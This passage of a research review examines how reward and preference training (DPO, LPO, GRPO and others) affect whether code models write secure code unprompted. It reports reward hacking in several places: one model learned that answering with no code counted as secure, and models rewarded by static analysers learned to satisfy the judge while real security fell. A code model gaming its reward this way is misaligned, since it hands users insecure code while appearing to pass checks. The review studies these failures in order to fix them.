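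Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. *CodeScaler* describes the usual reward as pass or fail on functional tests, and Wu and colleagues found that most benchmarks for writing code also score whether programs pass hidden tests. Some developers use reward models, but a paper quoted in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) says current ones have "limited proficiency" at judging anything besides functional correctness.

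Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on security tasks to find out what kinds of flaw get past functional tests (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*). All seven used the older model GPT-4o-mini. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the functional checks but was still vulnerable. In about half of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. One agent had to repair a program that built a system command from outside input. It limited the input length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The code still passed because the tests used only harmless input.

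These agents were asked to repair flaws in code, so the results are a poor guide to how agents handle plain requests. Some of the systems had a second agent to review the work, and Bai and colleagues report that these reviewers failed to stop the 170 confirmed cases. This is limited evidence against review, because any flaw that a reviewer caught and corrected would not have been counted.

The second half of the argument, that such rewards *taught* agents to stop when the tests pass, is an inference, because Sun and colleagues tested finished models and couldn't tell which stage of training produced the behaviour. The agents' actions are consistent with it. In the OpenSC session that ended in a crash, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the formatting of its change, looked for a way to compile it, found none and finished. Kimi-K3 tested its LSCBench program much more thoroughly but still delivered it with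 a flaw. Agents might also behave this way because models learned from human programmers, who usually work the same way.

Some of the evidence counts against rewards as the original cause. Base models, which have not been trained with rewards, already assign some vulnerable code a higher probability than the patched version. Models also copied from nearby code before coding agents existed. According to Sun and colleagues, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the early study of GitHub Copilot, found that secure or vulnerable examples in the prompt changed the security of Copilot's completions. Models can learn this habit from predicting code alone, because functions in the same project tend to resemble each other.

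Rewarding models for working code could still strengthen their habit of copying existing code. Code already in a project usually builds and works, so copying it is a good way to pass functional tests, whether or not it is secure. This is a plausible conjecture, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. Researchers would need to train a model further, rewarding it only for passing functional tests, and measure how much of its working code is secure before and after, in both secure and insecure repositories.

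## Can preference training make a model favour secure code?

Functional tests can't separate two programs that both work, but a developer can mark one of them as better. That makes preference training an obvious way to try to change an insecure default. Suppose a user asks for a function that looks up a person by name and doesn't mention security. Two answers might differ only in how they build the database command:

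`db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")`

The upper line is a parameterised query. The lower line joins the name directly into the command string, which leaves the query open to SQL injection. A developer who wants secure code marks the parameterised query as preferred and the joined string as rejected.

### What one update does

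DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains on such pairs with a single loss, a number that training tries to make smaller. For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( πθ(*y*⁺|*x*) / πref(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( πθ(*y*⁻|*x*) / πref(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the request, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. πθ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole answer, and πref is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to it. In *RAPO-Sol* (2026), which trains models to write blockchain contracts, the frozen copy is the fine-tuned model that DPO starts from. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) says that β controls how strongly the frozen copy restrains changes to the model.

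Each ratio measures how far training has moved the model towards or away from an answer. At the start the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the parameterised query and halves that of the joined string, then with β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Each update changes the model's parameters to widen the gap between the two ratios. The loss flattens as the gap grows, so a pair that the model already separates well has little further effect.

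*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula from reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model to get a high reward *r* while staying close to the frozen copy. The ideal model gives each answer *y* to a request *x* a probability proportional to πref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/πref) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same request, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

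The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers. The model starts with probabilities of 30% for the preferred answer, 20% for the rejected one and 50% for a third outside the pair. DPO can bring the loss to zero with final probabilities of 20%, 0% and 80%. In the paper's experiments with small code models, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell during DPO. In the database example, the answer that gains could be another parameterised query or another joined string with different variable names, and nothing in the pair determines which.

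### Most of each answer is the same

Secure and insecure versions of a program are often nearly identical. The training programs in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) average 367 tokens, and about 9% of those tokens are in code that a security fix changed. One pair differs only in whether an encryption key has 1,024 or 2,048 bits.

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of every token in each answer. Only the tokens before the first difference cancel out, because they are the same in both answers and follow the same text. If both lookup functions continue with the same twenty lines of formatting code, DPO makes those lines more likely after the parameterised query and less likely after the joined string, although they have nothing to do with security. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls a loss over the whole answer a "blunt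 instrument" for such small flaws.

### Earlier methods: SVEN and SafeCoder

Before researchers used preference losses for security, they had begun to train on only the code that security fixes changed. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which leaves the model's parameters untouched and learns a prefix, a short series of numerical vectors that the model processes before the prompt. He and Vechev trained the prefix on about 1,600 programs from GitHub security fixes that they had checked by hand. Training made the secure version of the changed code more likely relative to the insecure one, while keeping the model's predictions for the rest of the code close to the original.

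With the secure prefix, a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1%. A prefix trained to produce insecure code lowered the rate to 36.8%. Scores on the HumanEval coding test stayed close to the original model's. The test tasks described ordinary functions, such as removing an email address from a database, and the developer attached the prefix, so the user didn't have to ask for security. The prefix was only about 0.1% of the model's size, so it probably couldn't have taught the model much about security. The low original rate therefore more likely reflects an insecure default than a lack of knowledge.

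SafeCoder, a method from He and colleagues, mixes security examples into ordinary instruction tuning. For each security fix, it raises the probability of the changed tokens in the secure version and lowers that of the changed tokens in the insecure version. A mask, which marks each token with a one or a zero, excludes the unchanged tokens from this part of the training. The researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for security fixes but found only 465 usable examples, to which they added SVEN's data.

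The test prompts were plain requests, so SafeCoder's results show how careful the models were without being asked. After SafeCoder training, six models wrote secure code in about 90% of attempts, 21 to 30 percentage points more often than after ordinary instruction tuning. Their HumanEval scores were one to three points lower. A general security reminder raised the security scores of four other models from the period by only two to five points, so training improved security much more than the reminder did. Without the masks, SafeCoder's security scores fell by 10 to 12 points on the two models tested.

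Despite those averages, security got much worse on some tasks. After SafeCoder training, the smallest model, StarCoder-1B, passed the security check in one password-hashing task 3% of the time, compared with 97% after ordinary tuning. On a database query in the language Go, its pass rate fell from 81% to 5%. On weakness classes that the training didn't cover, three of the four models tested did not improve noticeably.

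### Pairs from a model's own mistakes

*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) dealt with the shortage of examples by having the model being trained produce them. Another model wrote programming tasks in which a particular mistake was likely, without mentioning the mistake. The model being trained answered them, and a static analyser picked out the flawed answers. The same model then repaired its code using the analyser's report. Each repaired program became the preferred answer in a training pair, with the flawed version as the rejected answer.

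These repairs are further evidence that a model can write a flaw even when it is able to avoid it. But a model trained only on such pairs may learn to add the same protection everywhere. For instance, a function that makes text safe for a web page would garble text that a program only prints on the screen. For ordinary requests, Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs that favoured ordinary code over the repaired program.

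The ordinary pairs were essential to keeping the model's code functional. With only 10% of them, the share of vulnerable answers from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from about 41% to 6%, but its score on functional tests fell from 43% to 15%. With 70% of them, the model looked worse on security alone, with 26% of its answers vulnerable, but it scored 45% on the functional tests.

On the full security test, ProSec reduced the share of vulnerable answers from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B. Training on SafeCoder's data at the same stage reduced it only to 45% and 40%. Functional scores rose slightly. The test consists of coding instructions that tend to trigger flaws. Xu and colleagues don't describe adding a security reminder, so the prompts appear to have been plain requests.

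Xu and colleagues mainly used SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy of the model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. On the same pairs, SimPO cut the share of vulnerable answers from 41% to 25%, while DPO cut it only to 35%. The researchers suspect that dividing by length helps, but they tuned the settings thoroughly only for SimPO.

### Restricting the preference to the tokens that matter

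*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) combined a preference loss with masks like SafeCoder's. Its method, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), starts from SimPO and counts only the tokens that differ between the two answers:

Δ = (β/|*y*⁺|) Σ *m*⁺ₜ log πθ(*y*⁺ₜ) − (β/|*y*⁻|) Σ *m*⁻ₜ log πθ(*y*⁻ₜ)

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − *m*⁺ₜ) log πθ(*y*⁺ₜ)

The masks *m*⁺ and *m*⁻ are 1 for a differing token and 0 for any other. |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer, and πθ(*y*ₜ) is the probability of token *t* given the request and everything before it. In this loss, β only scales the comparison, and γ is the margin by which the secure answer should lead. In the database example, the comparison covers the placeholder and the separate `name` in the secure answer, and the quotation marks and plus signs around `name` in the insecure one. The masks exclude the formatting code.

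The last term is ordinary training on the remaining tokens of the secure answer, with a small weight α. It is meant to preserve the model's ability to write a whole program. When the researchers removed it from StarCoder2-7B's training, insecure answers fell from 11.4% to 8.0%, but the functional score fell from 38.9% to 27.4%. They found that models trained without this term tended to write incoherent code, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure.

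Some of the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs are unrelated to security. In one training pair, the insecure program downloads a web page using an outdated encryption protocol and without checking the server's certificate. The secure program fixes both problems but also adds error handling, and the mask includes those tokens too. *SkelDPO* (2026) uses a similar localised loss to make programs faster, and selects the parts that matter most for speed.

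### How the DiSCo pairs were made

LPO's training set, DiSCo, contains 9,987 Python pairs covering 431 weakness classes. The researchers collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's site and the manuals of two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. They combined these with 75 libraries in which flaws are common, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a vulnerable program, a version with a minimal fix, and an explanation of each. GPT-4o also wrote a short instruction that didn't mention the flaw and could lead to either program.

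A security issue remained in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. The researchers sent GPT-4o the analysers' findings and asked it to try again, which cut the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4%, but the code became so over-engineered that models trained on it did worse. Some of the remaining flaws carried over to the trained models. GPT-4o often wrote passwords directly into its examples, and models trained with LPO continued to do so. The StarCoder2 model trained with LPO also still produced some SQL injection, which SafeCoder had eliminated in the same comparison.

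Before the preference step, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to write a security explanation and then the secure program. The explanation names and describes a weakness the code might have, and compares the unsafe and safe versions. This is meant to make the model consider what could go wrong before it writes any code. Prompts that name a weakness help more than general reminders, and here the model learns to name the weakness itself.

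### What LPO changed

The next table gives the share of SecurityEval answers with at least one security issue and the share of HumanEvalX answers that pass the functional tests on the first attempt.

| Model | Insecure, original | Insecure, fine-tuned | Insecure, DPO | Insecure, LPO | Working, original | Working, fine-tuned | Working, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
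| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 30.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

Fine-tuning on the secure programs and their explanations removed nearly half of the insecure answers. DPO and SimPO on the same data gave results within two points of fine-tuning's. LPO did much better and had the lowest insecure share in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security benchmark.

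*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that LPO also improved functional scores. Scores did rise relative to the original models, but most of that gain came from the fine-tuning. Compared with fine-tuning alone, LPO lowered Mistral-7B's HumanEvalX score by more than eight points. It also lowered all four models' scores on MBXP, a set of simpler programming tasks, by 0.3 to 3.5 points.

The researchers trained LPO with a larger β and a higher learning rate than SimPO, so the masks might not explain the whole difference. But the run without the last term of the loss used SimPO's β and still produced very few insecure answers, so the masks probably account for much of the effect.

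These results are weaker evidence about unprompted caution than SafeCoder's. The tasks don't ask for secure code, but the researchers ended each security prompt for the trained models with the heading "Security Thought", as in training. That heading cues the model to think about security before it writes any code. A developer could add it to every request automatically, so users would be protected without asking. But the results don't show what the model does when nothing in the prompt refers to security.

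The functional tests used a different heading that led straight to the code, so the model skipped the explanation it wrote first in the security tests. The results therefore can't show whether writing an explanation makes programs more or less likely to work. Leaving explanations out of the training hardly affected StarCoder2's security score but cut its functional score from 38.9% to 18.8%. The researchers think explanations keep the model from focusing too heavily on security.

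LPO carried over to new weakness classes better than SafeCoder did. The researchers removed every DiSCo pair for the classes in two benchmarks, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, and trained StarCoder2 again. The retrained model gave insecure answers to 16.6% of the SecurityEval prompts, compared with 11.4% after training on all the pairs and 56.3% originally. This may be because DiSCo covers many weakness classes, and the catalogue often lists related flaws under different numbers.

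### Is the preference step needed?

Yin and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the preferred answers, with DPO on six kinds of preference: correctness, security, cleanliness, speed, simplicity and brevity. For security, they took working solutions to programming puzzles and introduced vulnerabilities using ProSec's methods, producing 3,145 pairs. They trained six models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and tested them on CyberSecEval, which belongs to the same family of benchmarks as ProSec's test.

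| Model | Answers that passed the security check, original model | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from DPO | Gain from fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 77.4% | +12.9 | +3.5 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 71.7% | +14.0 | +1.6 | +14.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 75.3% | +13.6 | +1.3 | +13.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | +13.0 | +1.2 | +13.9 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 72.1% | +12.8 | +0.6 | +12.6 |
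| Qwen 7B | 70.2% | +16.6 | +1.7 | +16.2 |

Fine-tuning added 13 to 17 percentage points, and DPO alone added at most 3.5. Applying DPO after fine-tuning changed the result by less than a point in either direction. A method that combines the two losses stayed within about a point of fine-tuning.

Yin and colleagues explain this by dividing preferences into those with a best answer that a test can verify and those without one. They count security and correctness as verifiable, so a model can simply copy good examples. For speed and brevity, where a better program than the preferred one may exist, fine-tuning followed by DPO usually did better. Grouping security with correctness is debatable, because a program can pass a security check and still be unsafe.

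The comparison also has limits. Solutions to programming puzzles rarely need a database or a web server, so fine-tuning on them might partly teach a model to avoid risky operations. Yin and colleagues don't report whether the models trained for security still wrote working code. They describe no security reminder in the test, so the results appear to be for plain requests. The study covers only DPO over whole answers, and its findings are consistent with the LPO results, in which DPO also added almost nothing to fine-tuning while the masked loss added a good deal.

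### When one analyser both labels and scores

These security tests used static analysers to determine whether answers were secure. In most of the studies, the same tools also helped choose the training examples. CodeQL checked SafeCoder's training pairs and scored its answers, and CodeQL and Bandit did both for LPO. Xu and colleagues used one analyser to find flawed programs, check repairs and score the trained model. SVEN is a partial exception, because people had checked its training data.

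A trained model may improve only on flaws that the analyser has rules for, as in the Semgrep experiment by Improta and colleagues, and the test would miss the others. A model can also avoid the analyser's warnings without solving the problem. Xu and colleagues describe a request for a program that lists the files in a folder. A safe program would pass the user's input to the operating system in a form that can't become part of the command. The model might instead write a fixed example command that takes no input. The analyser would find no flaw, but the answer wouldn't demonstrate the safe method. Xu and colleagues therefore used repaired programs as preferred answers, rather than any answer that the analyser had passed.

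A different test can produce a very different score. In SafeCoder's own evaluation, its models' code was about 90% secure, but CodeQL looked for only one target weakness in each task, so that figure doesn't measure how often the code was free of flaws. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* tested SafeCoder models on SecurityEval with two analysers and counted any issue they found. About half of the answers were insecure, only four to seven percentage points fewer than for the original models. On LLMSecEval, three of the four SafeCoder models were less secure than the originals. The tasks also differed from SafeCoder's and included classes of weakness it hadn't trained on, so the choice of analysers doesn't explain the whole gap.

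Training also seems to work better on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Lee and colleagues compared seven ways of fine-tuning a small number of parameters on code that had passed three analysers. Two of them reduced SQL and command injection by 92%, but were less effective against path traversal and passwords written into the code. Lee and colleagues think avoiding those flaws requires an understanding of context. Veracode suggested the same kind of difficulty with cross-site scripting and log injection.

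Fine-tuning and preference training made small models choose secure code more often, including when requests didn't mention security. But none of these studies ran exploit tests, and they measured functionality on separate tasks, so it is unknown how many answers both worked and were secure. Xu and colleagues suggested moving from fixed pairs to reinforcement learning, in which a model would get feedback from analysers and compilers on code it writes during training.

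## Does rewarding code that survives security tests work better?

Preference training uses fixed pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a program scores each one. The scores therefore reflect mistakes the model is still making, and the model can be rewarded for a protection that no training example shows.

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO. The model answers each request several times, and training compares the answers with each other. For an answer with reward *r*, the calculation is:

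advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes four versions of the sign-up form. Two hash the passwords, one saves them as plain text, and one doesn't run. If the reward is 1 for passing functional tests and 0 otherwise, all three working forms have an advantage of 0.58, so training also makes the form that saves plain-text passwords more likely. If the reward is 1 only for forms that pass security tests too, the two that hash passwords have an advantage of 1 and the other two have −1.

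The reward has to cover functional tests as well as security tests. *PRECEPT* (2026), which describes a way for coding agents to improve from their own past work, points out that code can pass every security test by rejecting all input.

### A learned detector as the judge

Few programming tasks come with security tests, so some researchers have used another model to judge the code. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026; not the LSCBench team) introduced one such method, SecCoderX, in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They used a language model to turn known vulnerable code into about 24,000 ordinary-looking programming tasks in which the same weakness was likely to appear. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter detector to check whether an answer contained that weakness.

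On four collections of labelled code, the detector found 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. Wu and colleagues still preferred it to static analysis, which they considered too slow for training and unable to handle many incomplete programs.

They had no functional tests for their tasks either, so they compared each answer with what the model would have written before training. An answer gets 1 point for length if it has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, and loses 2 points if it is less than half as long or more than 50% longer. A structure score between 0 and 1 measures how similar the two programs are when names are ignored. The full reward is:

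reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + structure)

The format score is 1 if the code is marked up correctly. The security score is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. The next table shows the scores for three invented answers, with a structure score of 0.8 for the complete programs and 0 for the nearly empty one.

| Answer | Format | Security | Length | Last term | Reward |
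|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no flaw found | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Complete, flaw found | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Nearly empty, no flaw found | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |

A nearly empty answer therefore scores worse than a complete but insecure one.

Wu and colleagues tested three small models on CyberSecEval and CWEval. Their effective safety rate is similar to the secure pass rate but gives partial credit for secure code that partly works. It rose by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of its original value. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, while the functionality score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives roughly the secure share of working code, which rose from 57% to 64%. On CyberSecEval, however, a language model judged whether the code worked without anyone running it.

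They also trained this model without the security part of the reward. Functionality rose by about two points over the original model, and the safety rate changed by at most a point. This fits the prediction that security doesn't improve when the reward doesn't measure it, although the remaining reward was based on length and structure, not functional tests.

The study also measures security and functionality on the same programs for SafeCoder and ProSec, which earlier evidence on them had not done. On CWEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's effective safety rate fell from 32.9% to 16.0% with SafeCoder training and to 25.0% with ProSec training. Wu and colleagues did the ProSec training on this model themselves, so the ProSec result may depend on their settings.

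### Rewarding single tokens, or reasoning about rules

A single reward for a whole program doesn't show which lines earned it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SRCode, in which a teacher model marks the tokens that implement a protection, and each marked token earns a small bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, SRCode spreads a penalty over the whole program.

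Before this stage, the model practised finding and repairing flaws. With both stages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's secure pass rate on CWEval rose from 28.9% to 38.5% in C and C++ and from 45.0% to 54.2% in Python. Its scores on two general coding tests rose or stayed the same. Without the token rewards, reinforcement learning lowered the C and C++ score from 32.7% after the practice stage to 30.8%. CWEval has only 119 tasks across five languages, so these changes represent few programs. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the training is limited by the teacher's knowledge of security.

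In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about security rules before answering. They first trained the models on worked examples. A model asked to load a configuration file, for instance, would recall the relevant weakness class and choose the safe loading function. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a static analyser checked security and functional tests scored answers to a separate set of tasks.

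During this training, the model learned that an answer with no code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then changed the reward for security tasks so that only secure code earned the full 1, while a refusal earned 0.8. They kept some reward for refusals because their training also included malicious requests that the model should refuse.

A 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure answers on CodeLMSec, a benchmark scored by static analysis, rose from 39.6% to 54.7% after the worked examples and to 98.4% after reinforcement learning. On the Python tasks in CWEval, its secure pass rate rose from 48% to 52% after the worked examples and didn't improve further with reinforcement learning. All the CWEval scores compared here are multiples of four, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that the model gained only one secure program. The near-perfect CodeLMSec score is therefore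 a poor measure of how much secure, working code users would receive. The researchers also gave every model a system prompt with safety rules, so the models weren't responding to plain coding requests.

Among the older methods, their results support the loss that Wu and colleagues found with SafeCoder, but not the one found with ProSec. SafeCoder cut the CWEval score from 48% to 20%, while ProSec raised it to 56%.

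### Attacking the code instead of reading it

The detector, the teacher and the analyser all judge code without running it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with FALCON, a system that attacks the program. A language model writes scripts that send hostile input to the code. FALCON runs the scripts in an isolated environment and uses fixed rules to check for visible damage, such as a leaked file. It discards scripts that cause the damage themselves instead of through the code, because they would cause secure code to be penalised.

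The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO. Half the reward was the share of functional tests passed. The other half was for security, and only that half differed between versions. The table shows the secure pass rate on tests not used in the reward.

| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
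| Learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyser and scorer together | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks on the running code | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every version's reward kept rising during training. But when the reward came from the analyser or the scorer, the smaller model's secure pass rate eventually fell. The model was learning to satisfy the judge instead of writing safe, working code. Combining attacks with either judge worked better than attacks alone, and raised the larger model's secure pass rate to 71% or 77%, depending on the judge. Imperfect judges can evidently still add useful information when something else checks what the code does.

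Le and colleagues designed FALCON, so they had an interest in this result. But they gave all versions the same functional reward and trained each one three times. Their separate check of the judges also helps explain the difference. On CWEval programs and inputs with known outcomes, the static analyser CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable cases, while FALCON's fixed rules missed under 3%. An analyser can also provide no guidance at all. In a 20-prompt pilot in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), the analyser used there flagged nothing, so all versions of the model had the same security score.

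### What a less secure agent leaves out

These experiments mostly trained models to write short programs. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work in whole repositories. To learn what secure agents do differently, they first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open model that writes less secure code, on SusVibes tasks where both had written working code. A language model read the record of each run and marked where the agent had planned for a security risk, written a protection or tested one. It then checked whether this work concerned the flaw that the benchmark tests for.

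Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the relevant flaw. This could be just one of many differences between a strong model and a weaker one, so the researchers also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure solutions with its own insecure ones. Across 166 working solutions, passing the security tests correlated with planning for the relevant flaw (0.29), writing a protection against it (0.47) and testing for it (0.20).

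The figure for protections is nearly circular, since a program with the necessary protection should pass a test for it. The figure for planning is more informative, because an agent can plan for a danger and still fail to prevent it. But runs that included any kind of security test were slightly less likely to produce secure code (a correlation of −0.19), perhaps because agents test more when a task is difficult.

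### Four training tasks

The researchers used these findings to design four kinds of training example for Qwen 3.5 35B:

- In ordinary coding, the agent implements a feature from a description that doesn't name the weakness.
- Guided coding adds the weakness class or a description of the vulnerability.
- In security planning, the agent reads the ordinary description and identifies which weaknesses the feature could introduce, choosing from a list.
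- In security testing, the agent learns what the weakness is and writes a test that a vulnerable version fails and a secure version passes.

A larger model, MiniMax M2.7, attempted each task many times, and the researchers kept only successful attempts. A coding attempt counted as successful if it passed both functional and security tests. Of the 1,648 examples, 95 were for planning and 110 for testing.

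The ordinary coding examples included a general security reminder, and Wang and colleagues don't report separate results with and without it. Their results therefore show that an agent can learn to work out *which* danger applies, but they are weaker evidence that it will look for dangers when nothing mentions security.

### The reward scale

After this supervised stage, one version of the agent went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its reward depended on running the code:

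| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no change | −1 |
| The change can't be applied to the repository | −0.75 |
| The code fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
| The code works but fails the security tests | 0.5 |
| The code works and passes the security tests | 1 |

Making broken code work raises its score by one point, and making working code secure adds another half point. The two hashed sign-up forms from the start of the section would each score 1, the plain-text form 0.5 and the broken form −0.5. The hashed forms would each have an advantage of 0.82, and the broken form −1.63. The plain-text form's advantage would be zero, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it.

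The result would be worse if none of the four forms hashed the passwords. Three forms that store passwords in plain text and one broken form would score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which gives the plain-text forms an advantage of 0.58. Training would make insecure code more likely, just as a purely functional reward does. Wang and colleagues discard groups in which all scores are equal or none is above zero, but they would keep this one. The security part of the reward works only if the agent already writes secure code sometimes.

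### Learning to act without the hint

The researchers' other version was designed for tasks on which the agent rarely succeeds. It uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees the ordinary request and writes code. The teacher sees the request, the student's code so far, and a detailed hint about the hidden danger. Training moves the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's:

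loss = Σ *D*( π(· | request, hint, code so far) ‖ π(· | request, code so far) )

Here π is the model's probability for each possible next token, *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the sum runs over the tokens the student wrote. Each update changes only the student's probabilities.

Suppose the student is writing a database lookup and gives a placeholder a 30% probability of being the next token. With the hint, the same model gives it 90%. The update raises the student's probability, and after enough examples the model should use the placeholder without a hint. The student gets guidance at every token, even if none of its programs pass the security tests. The researchers combined this guidance with the ordinary reward.

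GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints in four levels of detail. Hints that only named the type of weakness barely improved security. The most detailed hints gave inputs that would trigger the flaw and described how secure code should respond. These helped much more, and the researchers used them. They conclude that the agent struggled to turn a known type of weakness into a concrete threat to the code it was writing, so at least for this model, an insecure default was only part of the problem.

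### Better security or just better programming?

The next table shows averages over three runs on two benchmarks. In AutoBaxBench, the agent writes web applications from scratch, as in *BaxBench*. In PatchEval-Gen, it implements features in real repositories, as in SusVibes. The last two columns are calculated from the pass rates.

| Benchmark and training | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Secure share of working code | Difference between the pass rates |
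|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AutoBaxBench** | | | | |
| Original model | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% | 15.2 points |
| Secure solutions only | 48.1% | 27.9% | 58% | 20.2 points |
| Four tasks | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% | 15.5 points |
| Four tasks, then rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% | 67% | 17.1 points |
| Four tasks, then self-teaching | 46.8% | 32.9% | 70% | 13.9 points |
| **PatchEval-Gen** | | | | |
| Original model | 58.3% | 13.3% | 23% | 45.0 points |
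| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 15% | 52.7 points |
| Four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 20% | 49.3 points |
| Four tasks, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 23% | 46.7 points |
| Four tasks, then self-teaching | 60.0% | 15.3% | 26% | 44.7 points |

Rewarding code that survives security tests raised the secure pass rate on AutoBaxBench by 15.4 points. Most of that gain came from better programming. If the share of working code that was secure had stayed at 55%, the increase in working code alone would have added about 9.4 points. The other six came from a rise in that share, so the agent also became more careful.

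Wang and colleagues measure progress by the difference between the two pass rates, which they call the security gap. On AutoBaxBench, this gap widened from 15.2 to 17.1 points with rewards, even though the secure share rose from 55% to 67%. The gap can grow just because more code works, and it would be zero for a model whose code never works. The secure share better measures whether an agent protects the programs people might actually use.

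Most of the improvement on AutoBaxBench came before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points to the secure pass rate and left the secure share about the same. Scores varied by up to two points between runs, so this gain could be chance. The planning and testing examples do seem to have helped. A training set of similar size without them produced a secure pass rate of 24.1% and a secure share of 55%, no higher than the original model's.

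The results for the last stage may also be too favourable. The paper describes the 420 AutoBaxBench and 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks in this test as held out, meaning the agent hadn't trained on them. But according to its appendix, the researchers used 140 of the 560 AutoBaxBench tasks and 100 of the 200 PatchEval-Gen tasks for the supervised stage, and the remaining 420 and 100 for rewards and self-teaching. Unless the appendix is wrong, the agent trained on the test tasks in the last stage and still improved only slightly.

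### Why real repositories were harder

Training on secure solutions alone raised the secure pass rate on AutoBaxBench but lowered it on PatchEval-Gen, from 13.3% to 9.3%, even though more of the agent's code worked there. Wang and colleagues think the agent imitated how the solutions implemented the feature without learning why they were safe. The best version, which used self-teaching, gained only two percentage points on PatchEval-Gen.

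One reason is that the agent seldom earned the full reward on PatchEval-Gen. During training, 15% of its attempts there passed both kinds of test, compared with about 30% on AutoBaxBench. With fewer secure attempts, more groups would resemble the one in which every working sign-up form was insecure.

The security tests may also have been at fault. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), led by the lead researcher on SecureVibe, examined such tests using 2,450 working solutions to tasks built from real vulnerabilities. The researchers settled disputed cases by attacking the code. The tests written by the projects' developers caught 98.3% of the vulnerable solutions but rejected 16.7% of the secure ones. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, they rejected every secure solution.

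Most of these mistakes came from tests that required the code to match a detail of the original fix. For example, a program can block an unauthorised visitor by showing an error or by redirecting them to another page, but a test might accept only one of these. New tests that checked whether the attack had any effect caught as many vulnerable solutions as the original tests and wrongly rejected only 2.8% of the secure ones. PatchEval-Gen uses the projects' original security tests, so its reward may have penalised some secure code.

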